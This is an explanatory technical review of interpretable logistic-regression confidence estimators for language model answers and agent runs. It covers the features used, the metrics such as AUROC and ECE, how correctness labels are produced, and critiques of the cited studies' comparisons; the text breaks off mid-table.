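# Interpretable logistic models as confidence estimators for language models, and what their coefficients reveal

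## Confidence, features and logistic regression

Large language models are programs that continue text, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Some of their answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A confidence estimator is a separate, usually much smaller model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so that a hospital or a help desk can use the answers that are probably right and send the doubtful ones to a person. Some estimators use a few measurements of each answer, called features, such as how closely repeated answers to the same question agree. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights are easy to read, which has encouraged researchers to treat them as an explanation of where the confidence comes from.

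### Confidence, uncertainty scores and stated confidence

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) defines the confidence of a response r to a query q as P(Y = 1 | Q = q, R = r), where Y is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. In practice an estimator uses only the features, so it estimates P(Y = 1 | features). Two responses with the same features therefore get the same confidence, even if one is obviously absurd. Estimators that use different features can also give the same response different confidences, such as 0.6 and 0.8, without either being wrong.

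Much of the literature produces a weaker kind of score that only ranks answers. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) sampled several answers to each question, used the similarities between them to place each answer as a point in space, and treated distance from the centre as a sign of doubt. They note that this distance could be 10 or 0.4, and that neither value can be read as a probability. A ranking is enough to withhold the worst tenth of the answers, but not to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 0.8, and a ranking score can't show whether an answer meets that threshold. Partly for these reasons, Mbacke and colleagues argue that methods should aim to estimate confidence, and that ranking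 scores should be used as features in a classifier fitted to produce a probability.

Lin and colleagues also distinguish the uncertainty of a question, which is the spread of a model's answers to it, from the confidence in one particular answer. Suppose a model is asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, and eight of ten sampled answers are Olympia and two are Corinth. The two answers deserve different levels of confidence, even though the question has a single uncertainty. In their experiments, measures of confidence in a particular answer generally predicted its correctness better than measures of the question's uncertainty.

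One can also ask the language model how sure it is and use the number it gives as a feature in the estimator. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish this stated confidence ("I am 80% sure") from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One of these signals can be reliable while another is not. Stated confidence in particular tends to be too high.

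### Correctness labels

An estimator learns which features go with correct answers from examples that already have a correctness label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Question sets usually come with reference answers, but a person or program must still decide whether a freely worded answer matches the reference. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 26 used a language model as judge, 19 measured word overlap with the reference, and only 6 used human labellers. Of the 61 papers with automated labels, 14 checked them against human labels.

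Word overlap is the least demanding procedure. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) build it into their definition of confidence, P(λ(y, f(x)) ≥ θ | x), where x is the prompt, f(x) the model's answer, y the reference, λ a measure of similarity and θ a threshold. They use ROUGE, a family of overlap scores between 0 and 1, for λ and set θ to 0.3. Such an estimator therefore predicts resemblance to the reference. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives two reasons why resemblance can differ from correctness: an acronym may share no words with the full name it stands for, and a threshold suited to one dataset may fail where the references are terse or the model wordy.

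An AI judge grades an answer using the question and a reference. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade answers between 0 and 1, counted those above 0.7 as correct, and found by human checking that about 95% of the verdicts were accurate. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, collected human labels for 450 answers, with four annotators per answer, and AI judges came closest to those labels. However, the verdicts are partly random, so a second run can label the same answer differently. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), most earlier studies do not account for this. In a small check in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), with 50 pairs of answers per dataset, both ROUGE and an AI judge agreed adequately with a person on short answers, but long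 answers were much harder to judge.

How much damage bad labels do depends on the kind of error. Santilli and colleagues prove that errors unrelated to a score make it look worse than it is without favouring any method. Errors that depend on something the score also depends on bias the comparison. Their example is length. The common form of ROUGE favours short answers, and several uncertainty scores rise with length, so answer length alone looked like a competitive predictor of correctness under overlap labels, but it came last when AI judges supplied the labels. Ilia and Aziz add that label errors hurt the best scores most. The score that ranked first of seven under human labels often fell to between fourth and sixth under poor labelling procedures.

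A fitted estimator is more vulnerable to labelling errors than a fixed score, because its weights adjust to the labels. If the labelling procedure marks down long answers, any feature that increases with length will tend to get a negative weight, which a reader may mistake for a finding about the language model.

### Measuring ranking and calibration

Discrimination is the ability to place correct answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals a simple probability:

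AUROC = P(confidence of a random correct answer > confidence of a random wrong answer)

Suppose two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Dividing all four confidences by ten would not change the AUROC, but they would no longer be usable as probabilities.

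An estimator is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number of answers n_m in it:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

If a bin has a mean confidence of 0.85 and 70% of its answers are correct, its gap is 0.15. The result depends on the bin boundaries, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify the ones they choose.

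Ranking and calibration can vary independently. Mbacke and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and found that its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.322. Temperature scaling, which rescales all the confidences using one fitted number, reduced the ECE to 0.016. The AUROC stayed at 0.715 because temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order.

The reverse case is a constant forecast, such as an estimator that returns 0.7 for every answer from a language model that is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. Every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer is a tie, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.5. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence of a good estimator.

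The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between confidence p and label y:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

The remaining measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), evaluates selective answering. In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) rejected a growing share of the cases that medical classifiers were least certain about and plotted accuracy on the rest. The curves of two classifiers can cross. On one synthetic dataset, a support vector machine was more accurate than a random forest with no rejection (87% to 85%), but less accurate once both could reject half the cases. The AUARC averages accuracy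 over all rejection rates. If cases are rejected in random order, it equals the accuracy without rejection.

The table gives all four measures for imaginary estimators attached to the same language model, which is right 70% of the time.

| Confidence returned | AUROC | ECE | Brier | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 for one half and 0.5 for the other, both matching the true frequency | 0.74 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
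| The same two halves, with 0.45 and 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 1 for every correct answer, 0 for every wrong one | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Even a perfect confidence estimator has an AUARC below 1, because the language model's mistakes lower accuracy until all of them are rejected. The maximum depends heavily on the model. Lin and colleagues report a maximum of about 0.23 for the open model OPT on Natural Questions and 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on the trivia set TriviaQA. AUARC values are therefore comparable only between estimators judged on the same answers.

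### The logistic formula

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. With features x, weights (or coefficients) w and a constant b, the intercept,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w·x)))

where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. The sum can be any number, and the function around it, the sigmoid, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, this amounts to treating the sum as log-odds, since turning the formula round gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w·x. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, and positive values mean that the answer is more likely right than wrong.

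An example estimator has two features and made-up weights. The first feature, lexical agreement, is the average overlap in wording between repeated answers, from 0 to 1. The second is the number of distinct meanings among those answers, where answers that say the same thing count as one.

log-odds = −1 + 3 × (lexical agreement) − 0.5 × (number of distinct meanings)

With an agreement of 0.8 and a single meaning, the log-odds are −1 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, and the confidence is 0.71. With an agreement of 0.2 and four meanings, the log-odds are −1 + 0.6 − 2 = −2.4, and the confidence is 0.08. Agreement accounts for 1.8 of the 3.3-unit difference in log-odds, and the number of meanings accounts for the other 1.5.

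Each weight is the change in log-odds when its feature increases by one unit and the other feature is held fixed. Raising agreement by 0.1 always adds 0.3 to the log-odds, but the effect on the probability depends on its starting value. The same increase raises the probability from 0.71 to 0.77 in the confident case and from 0.08 to 0.11 in the doubtful one.

### Fitting the weights

Fitting means choosing b and w so that the confidences suit the labels of a training set. The quantity to minimise is the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which for one answer is

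−y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The log loss for a confidence of 0.71 is 0.34 if the answer is correct and 1.24 if it is wrong. A confidence of 0.08 in an answer that turns out correct gives a loss of about 2.5. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the best possible predictor under it is the true probability of correctness given the features. Logistic regression comes close to that predictor only where the true log-odds are roughly a weighted sum of the features, and only for cases that resemble the training data. If the intercept is not penalized, the average confidence on the training set is guaranteed to equal the share of correct answers, so the model matches the constant forecast on average and adds whatever ranking the features allow.

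With many features or few examples, minimising log loss alone leads to overfitting: the weights also fit accidents of the sample. The common remedy adds a penalty on the size of the weights, with a strength λ that the researcher sets:

- L1: average log loss + λ Σ |w_i|
- L2: average log loss + (λ/2) Σ w_i²

The L2 penalty pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so weights rarely reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard on weights of any size, so it also selects features by giving a weight of exactly 0 to those that improve the fit too little. According to scikit-learn's *Linear Models* documentation, this widely used software library applies a penalty by default, which is normal in machine learning but unusual in statistics. Weights fitted with the default settings are therefore smaller overall than they would be without a penalty.

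A penalty on the size of the weights depends on the units of the features. Measuring agreement in per cent instead of as a fraction would shrink its weight from 3 to 0.03, which would incur almost no penalty. Researchers therefore usually standardise each feature first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

An estimator has to be tested on held-out data, meaning answers that were not used to fit it. Pedapati and colleagues fitted their logistic regression on 1,000 questions per dataset and evaluated it on the remaining several thousand. Choosing λ also requires held-out data, which cross-validation provides without using up the test set. One divides the training data into k parts, fits the model on all but one, scores it on the part left out, repeats this for every part and keeps the λ with the best average score. Mbacke and colleagues tuned an L1-penalised logistic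 regression this way, with AUROC as the score. AUROC does not measure calibration, so they then applied temperature scaling.

### A readable formula and readable inputs

Researchers call estimators of this kind interpretable, which can mean that the formula is simple enough to follow or that the inputs are quantities whose meaning a person knows. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several such notions. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every part has an intuitive explanation, including the inputs, which rules out models with anonymous or highly engineered features. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) sets the same condition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a looser definition and counts linear models as decomposable because each feature has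 one weight whose sign and size show its contribution. The stricter definition is the useful one for confidence estimators, because a feature's contribution explains very little if the reader doesn't know what the feature measures.

A logistic regression can have a simple formula and still be hard to interpret if its inputs have no readable meaning. A logistic probe is an example. Its inputs are a language model's hidden state, the vector of internal activations that the model computes at every token (a word or piece of a word). With 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,096 weights and an intercept. The formula is the same as in the two-feature example, and a researcher can inspect every weight. But activation number 2,017 has no name, so a weight of 0.3 on it doesn't explain why the confidence went up. How accurately the probe predicts is a separate question.

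Some classifiers are only partly interpretable. Those of Mbacke and colleagues combine uncertainty scores with up to 44 features from the 20 most similar past questions, such as whether the model answered each of them correctly. Each feature is easy to understand, but few people could keep all the weights in mind at once. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

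Even when the formula and the inputs are both readable, a coefficient describes the estimator, and any conclusion about the language model needs evidence from outside the regression. Lipton retells a medical example in which a model predicting death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge the effect of asthma. In the two-feature estimator, the weight of 3 reflects that agreement went together with correctness in the training data, under the conditions in which the answers were sampled. If an engineer switches off the randomness in sampling, the language model repeats itself word for word, so agreement and the number of meanings both become 1. The estimator then returns 0.82 for every question, including those the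 language model gets wrong.

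## Estimators built from a model's answers

Agreement between repeated answers is only informative if something makes the answers vary. Most earlier methods relied on random sampling to produce different answers to the same prompt. Pedapati and colleagues also edited the prompt in ways that should make no difference, reasoning that a guess is more likely than a well-founded answer to change under such edits. They measured how much the answers varied under each kind of edit and used the measurements as features in a logistic regression. The study dates from 2024 and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

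### Six ways to look for variation

The method uses six procedures:

- Repeated sampling leaves the prompt alone and collects five answers. One comes from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and one from beam search, which compares several continuations and keeps the most probable. The other three come from random sampling among the likelier tokens.
- Paraphrasing sends the text through translation software from English to French and back. The researchers first tried having a language model write the paraphrase, but it left out parts of longer passages.
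- Sentence reordering takes out five sentences that name people, places or other entities and puts them back at random positions.
- Entity repetition adds two extra copies of one such sentence.
- Stopword removal deletes common words such as "the" and "to" but keeps negations.
- The contradiction check splits one longer answer into two parts and estimates the probability that the parts contradict each other.

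The four editing procedures change the passage if the prompt contains one, and otherwise change the question. To test whether the edits preserved the meaning, Pedapati and colleagues used an entailment model, a small language model that estimates whether one text follows from another. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the model classified more than 99% of the edited prompts as following from the originals under every type of edit. This is a weak test, because a passage still follows from the original after losing the sentence that contains the answer.

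Some of the procedures do little on some tasks. Reordering can't change a one-sentence question, so on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which supply no passage, it mostly amounts to another round of sampling. The contradiction check needs a multi-sentence answer, but the prompts for TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA (a set of conversational questions about a passage) included an instruction to answer in fewer than five words, and the prompt for Natural Questions included short example answers. The check therefore can't have contributed much to the question-answering results.

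### From one question to eleven numbers

Each of the first five procedures yields five answers and two features. The first feature is the number of distinct meanings among the answers. The entailment model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers count as the same if each follows from the other. Pedapati and colleagues give the example of "excellent", "great", "bad", "subpar" and "fantastic", which have two meanings between them. The second feature is overlap in wording, measured by the mean ROUGE score over all pairs of answers. The contradiction check adds one feature, the highest probability of contradiction found in five random splits, for a total of eleven.

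For example, one of their SQuAD questions asks which country Normandy is in. The passage says that the Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region of France, and descended from raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway. In the table, the first four answers in the top row and the first answer in every other row come from the paper. The rest are made up to complete the sets of five.

| Procedure | Answers | Distinct meanings | Average overlap |
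|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | France, Denmark, Iceland, Norway, France | 4 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrasing | Iceland, Iceland, Iceland, France, France | 2 | 0.4 |
| Sentence reordering | Denmark, Denmark, France, France, Norway | 3 | 0.2 |
| Entity repetition | France, France, France, France, Denmark | 2 | 0.6 |
| Stopword removal | Norway, Norway, Norway, Denmark, France | 3 | 0.3 |

Two one-word answers have an overlap of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ, so the average overlap is the share of the ten pairs that match. The sample answer for the contradiction check is "Normandy is located in Denmark. Normandy is located in Iceland." An entailment model should give this a high probability of contradiction, say 0.97. The complete feature row is 4, 0.1, 2, 0.4, 3, 0.2, 2, 0.6, 3, 0.3 and 0.97. The regression should compute a low confidence from this row.

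The first ten features describe the whole set of answers, and nothing in the row identifies the one the user receives. The correct answer, France, would therefore get the same confidence as the wrong answer, Denmark. In Lin and colleagues' terms, these features measure the uncertainty of the question, and the regression uses them to predict whether an answer is correct.

The contradiction feature is also defined unclearly. The paper's text defines it as a probability of contradiction, but the pseudocode computes the probability that one part of the answer entails the other. A high value indicates inconsistency under the first definition and consistency under the second, so interpreting the sign of the feature's weight requires knowing which definition the software used.

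To produce the label, the pseudocode draws five new answers, computes a ROUGE score against the reference answer and assigns a 1 if the score is above 0.3. It doesn't specify how five answers produce one score. In the Normandy example the reference is "France", so the answer "France" scores 1 and "Denmark" scores 0. A correct answer worded differently from the reference can still get a 0. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the reference is just "no", so ROUGE gives no credit to the reply that some animals were mean to the others.

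### Scores on models from 2019 to 2023

Pedapati and colleagues tested the method on four question-answering datasets with four language models: Llama 2 13B, Flan-UL2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. They also tested two older summarisation models, BART and Pegasus, on news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. For each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, they used 1,000 cases for training and the rest for evaluation, which left between about 6,800 and 9,600 questions, or 3,000 articles. The models are from 2019 to 2023, so the results are dated.

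The comparison included seven existing scores. Two, the number of distinct meanings and the overlap in wording, were also features of the new method. Three came from Lin and colleagues, who treat the answers as points in a network with stronger links between more similar answers. Their eigenvalue score counts meanings but can take fractional values, such as 2.3, when answers partly agree. Their degree score reflects how closely an answer resembles the others on average, and their eccentricity score measures distance from the centre. The remaining two were semantic entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread over different meanings, and the language model's stated confidence, averaged over five requests.

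The table gives the AUROC of the best existing score for each combination, followed by that of the regression.

| Dataset | Llama 2 13B | Flan-UL2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79, 0.88 | 0.87, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.94, 0.96 |
| SQuAD | 0.74, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.91 |
| CoQA | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.79, 0.81 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.78, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.93 |

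The regression beat the best existing score in all 16 cases, by about 0.07 on average. The gains were smallest for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, at 0.02 to 0.05. GPT-4's stated confidence was its best existing score on every dataset, and asking for it five times worked nearly as well as computing eleven features from about 25 answers.

The method did much worse on summaries. Its AUROC for Pegasus was 0.77 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.73 on XSum, slightly ahead of the existing scores. For BART it was 0.57 on both datasets, not far above guessing. Overlap in wording, one of the regression's features, did better by itself, with 0.60 and 0.59. Pedapati and colleagues repeated the summary tests with GPT-4 rating the similarity between each summary and the reference. The AUROCs for BART rose to 0.64 and 0.61, but overlap in wording still matched the regression on one dataset and beat it on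 the other.

The regression's ECE was 0.01 to 0.06 on questions and 0.07 to 0.20 on summaries. BART again had the worst values.

The AUARC results look impressive at first but are hard to believe. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, the regression scored 0.68 and the best existing score 0.37. If a language model is right in a share a of cases, even a perfect ranking only reaches an AUARC of

a − a ln(a)

so a value of 0.68 requires a to be at least 0.32. The regression's ranking was far from perfect, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the true share would have to be nearer 0.4. Rejecting answers at random would then give an AUARC of about 0.4, which is higher than all seven existing scores, although every one of them ranked better than chance by AUROC. The 0.68 and the 0.37 probably don't come from the same answers and labels. The BART results have a similar problem, since the regression had the lower AUROC but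 an AUARC about half as high again. Even taken at face value, the AUARC results include three ties and one defeat, for Mistral on CoQA (0.61 against 0.64). The AUROC results are the safer guide.

With 250 labels instead of 1,000, the regression's AUROC on the question-answering tasks fell by 0.03 on average. It still beat the best existing score in 13 of the 16 cases, tied in two and lost in one. The largest drop was for Flan-UL2 on Natural Questions, where the AUROC was 0.93 with 1,000 labels, 0.87 with 500 and 0.86 with 250. Collecting three answers per procedure instead of five lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03.

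### Were the comparisons fair?

The regression had the advantage of using more answers than the existing scores, and it also had labelled examples. Pedapati and colleagues removed the first advantage by giving every method the same number of queries. This changed the AUROCs of the existing scores by at most 0.01.

The scores that Pedapati and colleagues compared with their regression may have been unusually weak in their set-up. Using a Llama 2 model on TriviaQA, they measured an AUROC of about 0.77 for the eigenvalue score and 0.88 for their regression. When Lin and colleagues tested Llama 2 on the same dataset, the eigenvalue score had an AUROC of 0.86 with five answers and 0.89 with 20. The difference between the two studies' results for the eigenvalue score is as large as the advantage that Pedapati and colleagues report for their method. The numbers aren't directly comparable, though,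 because the studies used different prompts and labels, with GPT-3.5 judging the answers in one and ROUGE in the other.

The regression still had the second advantage, its use of labels. Lin and colleagues also set aside 1,000 labelled questions but used them only to choose a couple of settings for their scores, whereas the regression used the labels for each dataset and model to fit a weight for every feature. How much this difference matters depends on how success is measured.

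Having labels matters a great deal for calibration. A count of meanings isn't a probability, so its ECE depends on how it is converted into a number between 0 and 1, and Pedapati and colleagues don't describe a conversion. Lin and colleagues used a simple one. They sorted answers into 15 bins by score and replaced each score with the share of correct answers among the labelled examples in that bin. For the original Llama on TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error of the eccentricity score to 0.026. The regression's low ECE therefore comes mostly from having labels, which could be used to calibrate any score.

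AUROC is different because logistic regression on one feature either keeps the order of the answers or reverses it, so labels can't improve the ranking produced by a single score. The gain in AUROC must come from combining features, but the edited prompts may not have been necessary. A fair test would fit one regression to the two features from ordinary sampling and another to all eleven, with the same labels and the same number of answers. The study has no such test. The coefficients and the researchers' trials of one model's regression on another model's answers provide only indirect evidence.

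The labels may also unfairly favour the method, because ROUGE is used to compute both the labels and five of the features. Anything that generally raises overlap in wording, such as a tendency to answer in one or two standard words, can therefore make the features look more predictive than they are. The instruction to answer in fewer than five words limits this effect on questions but not on summaries.

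### Comparing each answer with the others

The 2024 method gives every answer to a question the same feature values, so its features can't separate good answers from bad ones. Another group at IBM computed separate features for each answer instead. *SIMBA UQ*, by Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), describes a classifier that uses 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures, which set how random the sampling is. For each answer, the classifier receives its similarity to each of the other 29, measured as the number of distinct words the two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. An answer that resembles most of the others therefore has very different features from one that resembles few. *Assessing Confidence in Large Language Models by Classifying Task Correctness*, an abstract from the 2025 ICLR conference, describes an earlier version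 with tests on six datasets.

The 2025 paper uses nine datasets. Three involve turning a question into an SQL database query, which allows a better label than text matching because a query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. On one of these, Spider, the AUROC for Code Llama was 0.69, against 0.68 for a simple average of the similarities. The calibration error fell much further, from 0.238 to 0.036, measured with a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin. Bhattacharjya and colleagues describe the AUROC gains across the datasets as moderate.

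The largest gains were on CoQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.71 to 0.95 for the smaller Granite 3.1 8B. These numbers are somewhat suspect. Even when Bhattacharjya and colleagues picked the highest-confidence answer to each question, at most 38% of Llama 3.3's answers were counted as correct. Lin and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 to judge answers, found that the older Llama 2 was right 79% of the time on the same dataset. The labels probably explain the difference. Bhattacharjya and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its ROUGE score was above 0.5, and correct but wordy answers often score lower. On CoQA, the classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise short answers.

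Most of these results come from a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Logistic regression was only slightly worse. On BIRD, another SQL dataset, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the forest, and both reached 0.77 when ROUGE was the measure of similarity. A logistic version would have readable inputs, but its individual weights would mean little. Five answers sampled at the same temperature are interchangeable, so if similarity to the second gets a larger weight than similarity to the third, the difference is due to chance.

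### Adding the record on similar questions

All the features so far come from answers to the question at hand. Mbacke and colleagues (August 2026) add information about the language model's past performance on similar questions. They point out that anyone deploying an uncertainty score should first test it on labelled data from the intended task, so the labels usually exist already. They reuse this data to fit a classifier.

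The method divides the labelled questions into a training set and a reference set. An embedding model turns every question into a vector, so that questions about similar things have similar vectors. For each training question, the method finds the 20 nearest questions in the reference set and records how similar each one is and whether the language model answered it correctly. The mean and standard deviation of the similarity values and of the correctness values bring the total to 44 features. Mbacke and colleagues chose the reference set to be as varied as possible, but this worked only slightly better than choosing it at random.

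The remaining features are existing scores. One is the model's stated confidence in its answer, which doesn't require any more answers. Four others require 20 additional answers sampled at a high temperature. The best known of these is semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and computes

−Σ p_g ln(p_g)

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. If eight of ten answers are Olympia and two are Corinth, the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten agree it is 0, and it is highest when every answer has a different meaning. The other three scores use the same judgments of similarity between answers, among them the eigenvalue score of Lin and colleagues. Computing all four costs hardly more than computing one, because generating the answers takes most of the time.

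Mbacke and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and a random forest and kept whichever had the higher AUROC. The table gives their results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning, SciQ has multiple-choice questions about school science, and SimpleQA has short factual questions from OpenAI.

| AUROC for GPT-4.1 | Stated confidence | Best score from repeated sampling | Classifier without repeated sampling | Classifier with all features |
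|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

With all its features, the classifier beat the best single score on every dataset, by 0.013 to 0.059. The gain on Natural Questions is clear, since results there varied by only about 0.008 between runs. The gains on the other three datasets are at most slightly larger than the variation between runs, though the fact that all three are positive is some evidence of a real improvement. Results were similar for the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1, where the classifier scored slightly below the best single score in one of eight comparisons.

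Combining the scores is useful in practice because the best single score changes from task to task. Stated confidence was far better than repeated sampling on the multiple-choice sets and far worse on SimpleQA. Picking the wrong score in advance could lower AUROC by up to 0.24, while the classifier was close to or above the better score on every task.

Without the 20 additional answers, most of the improvement disappeared. Using only stated confidence and the record on similar questions, the classifier gained 0.035 over stated confidence on SimpleQA, 0.020 on Natural Questions and almost nothing on the two multiple-choice sets. So past questions seem to help only a little when added to stated confidence. Mbacke and colleagues didn't test a classifier with all the scores but no past questions, so it is unknown whether past questions help more alongside the repeated-sampling scores.

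Logistic regression alone performed well. Its AUROCs for GPT-4.1 were 0.764, 0.747, 0.903 and 0.780, in the order of the table, and the random forest was clearly better only on Natural Questions (0.774). The regression's weakest result was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on SciQ, where it averaged 0.817, with large variation between runs, while the model's stated confidence alone reached 0.853.

This study also compares the classifier's calibration with that of temperature scaling, another method that uses labels. The 2024 study had no such comparison. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-4.1's stated confidence to 0.023 on CommonsenseQA, 0.016 on Natural Questions and 0.008 on SciQ. The full classifier did no better on any of these datasets, with ECEs of 0.024, 0.029 and 0.008.

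SimpleQA was the exception, with an ECE of 0.183 after temperature scaling and 0.040 for the classifier. This is probably because temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, so a confidence above one half stays above one half. If a model gives nearly all its answers a confidence above one half but most of them are wrong, no temperature can correct the overconfidence. Logistic regression has an intercept, which can lower all the confidences together.

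Both the 2024 and the 2026 methods need new labels for each task, and the 2026 method also needs enough past questions that every new question has close neighbours. Mbacke and colleagues consider this a minor burden because developers normally collect such data anyway. The additional answers are harder to avoid, since the model must generate them for every question. A team that can generate only one answer per question loses little by using stated confidence with temperature scaling, except on a task like SimpleQA. On the other three datasets, the AUROC of stated confidence with temperature scaling was at most 0.02 below that of the classifier without repeated sampling, and its ECE was slightly lower.

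## Estimators built from an agent's whole run

Comparing repeated answers is practical when each answer takes one call to a language model, but a model working as an agent makes a series of calls. It writes a search query or some code, receives the result, and continues until it gives a final answer. This whole process is called a run. Twenty extra runs take about twenty times as much computation as one, so researchers have looked for signs of failure within a single run.

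### Why the last step can mislead

The simplest way to estimate confidence in an agent's answer is to use the language model's confidence in its final step, but this can miss an early mistake that affected the later steps. For example, if an agent opens the wrong company's annual report and copies a revenue figure from it, the words of the answer can have high probabilities because the figure really is in the report.

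Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs on coding, computer-use and science tasks, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, agents went on to solve the task only 30.5% of the time. On coding tasks, 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. In 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding from 1,794 coding runs, where the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. These results show that an observer learns little from the last step, but the model's own confidence may be more informative, since it may fall where an annotator sees nothing wrong.

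The damage from a mistake also depends on the task. Coding agents often overlooked their mistakes but still solved their tasks 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Computer-use agents got less useful feedback and succeeded only 19% of the time. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), web search tends to make agents overconfident because its results are noisy, while code interpreters reduce overconfidence.

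In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), of the software company Salesforce, give a simple argument for expecting last-step confidence to be too high. Suppose a task has T parts, all of which must be right, and part t is right with probability p_t. If the mistakes are independent,

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T ≤ p_T

If a run has ten parts, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, the confidence in the last part suggests a 95% chance of success, but the true chance is 60% if mistakes are independent and any mistake makes the run fail. Real runs don't meet these assumptions, because agents sometimes repair mistakes and mistakes cluster. If two steps are each right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of runs when mistakes are independent, but in 90% when they always fall in the same runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification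 for LLM Agents* that calibrated confidence in every step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the run. Fitting an estimator to the outcomes of whole runs is therefore safer than multiplying step confidences.

### Forty-eight features from token probabilities

The Salesforce method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, is a logistic regression that predicts whether a run succeeded. Its inputs come from the probabilities that the language model assigns to tokens as it writes each step. Since runs differ in length, the method reduces each one to 48 numbers in four families:

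- Dynamics (19 features) covers changes in confidence, mostly from step to step.
- Position (14 features) describes the first and last steps.
- Stability (10 features) summarises the variation within steps over the whole run.
- Structure (5 features) counts steps and tokens.

The table shows an imaginary run with three very short steps. Zhang and colleagues describe their inputs only as positive confidence values, which are assumed here to be token probabilities. The spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

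| Step | Token probabilities | Mean (x) | Spread (ρ) |
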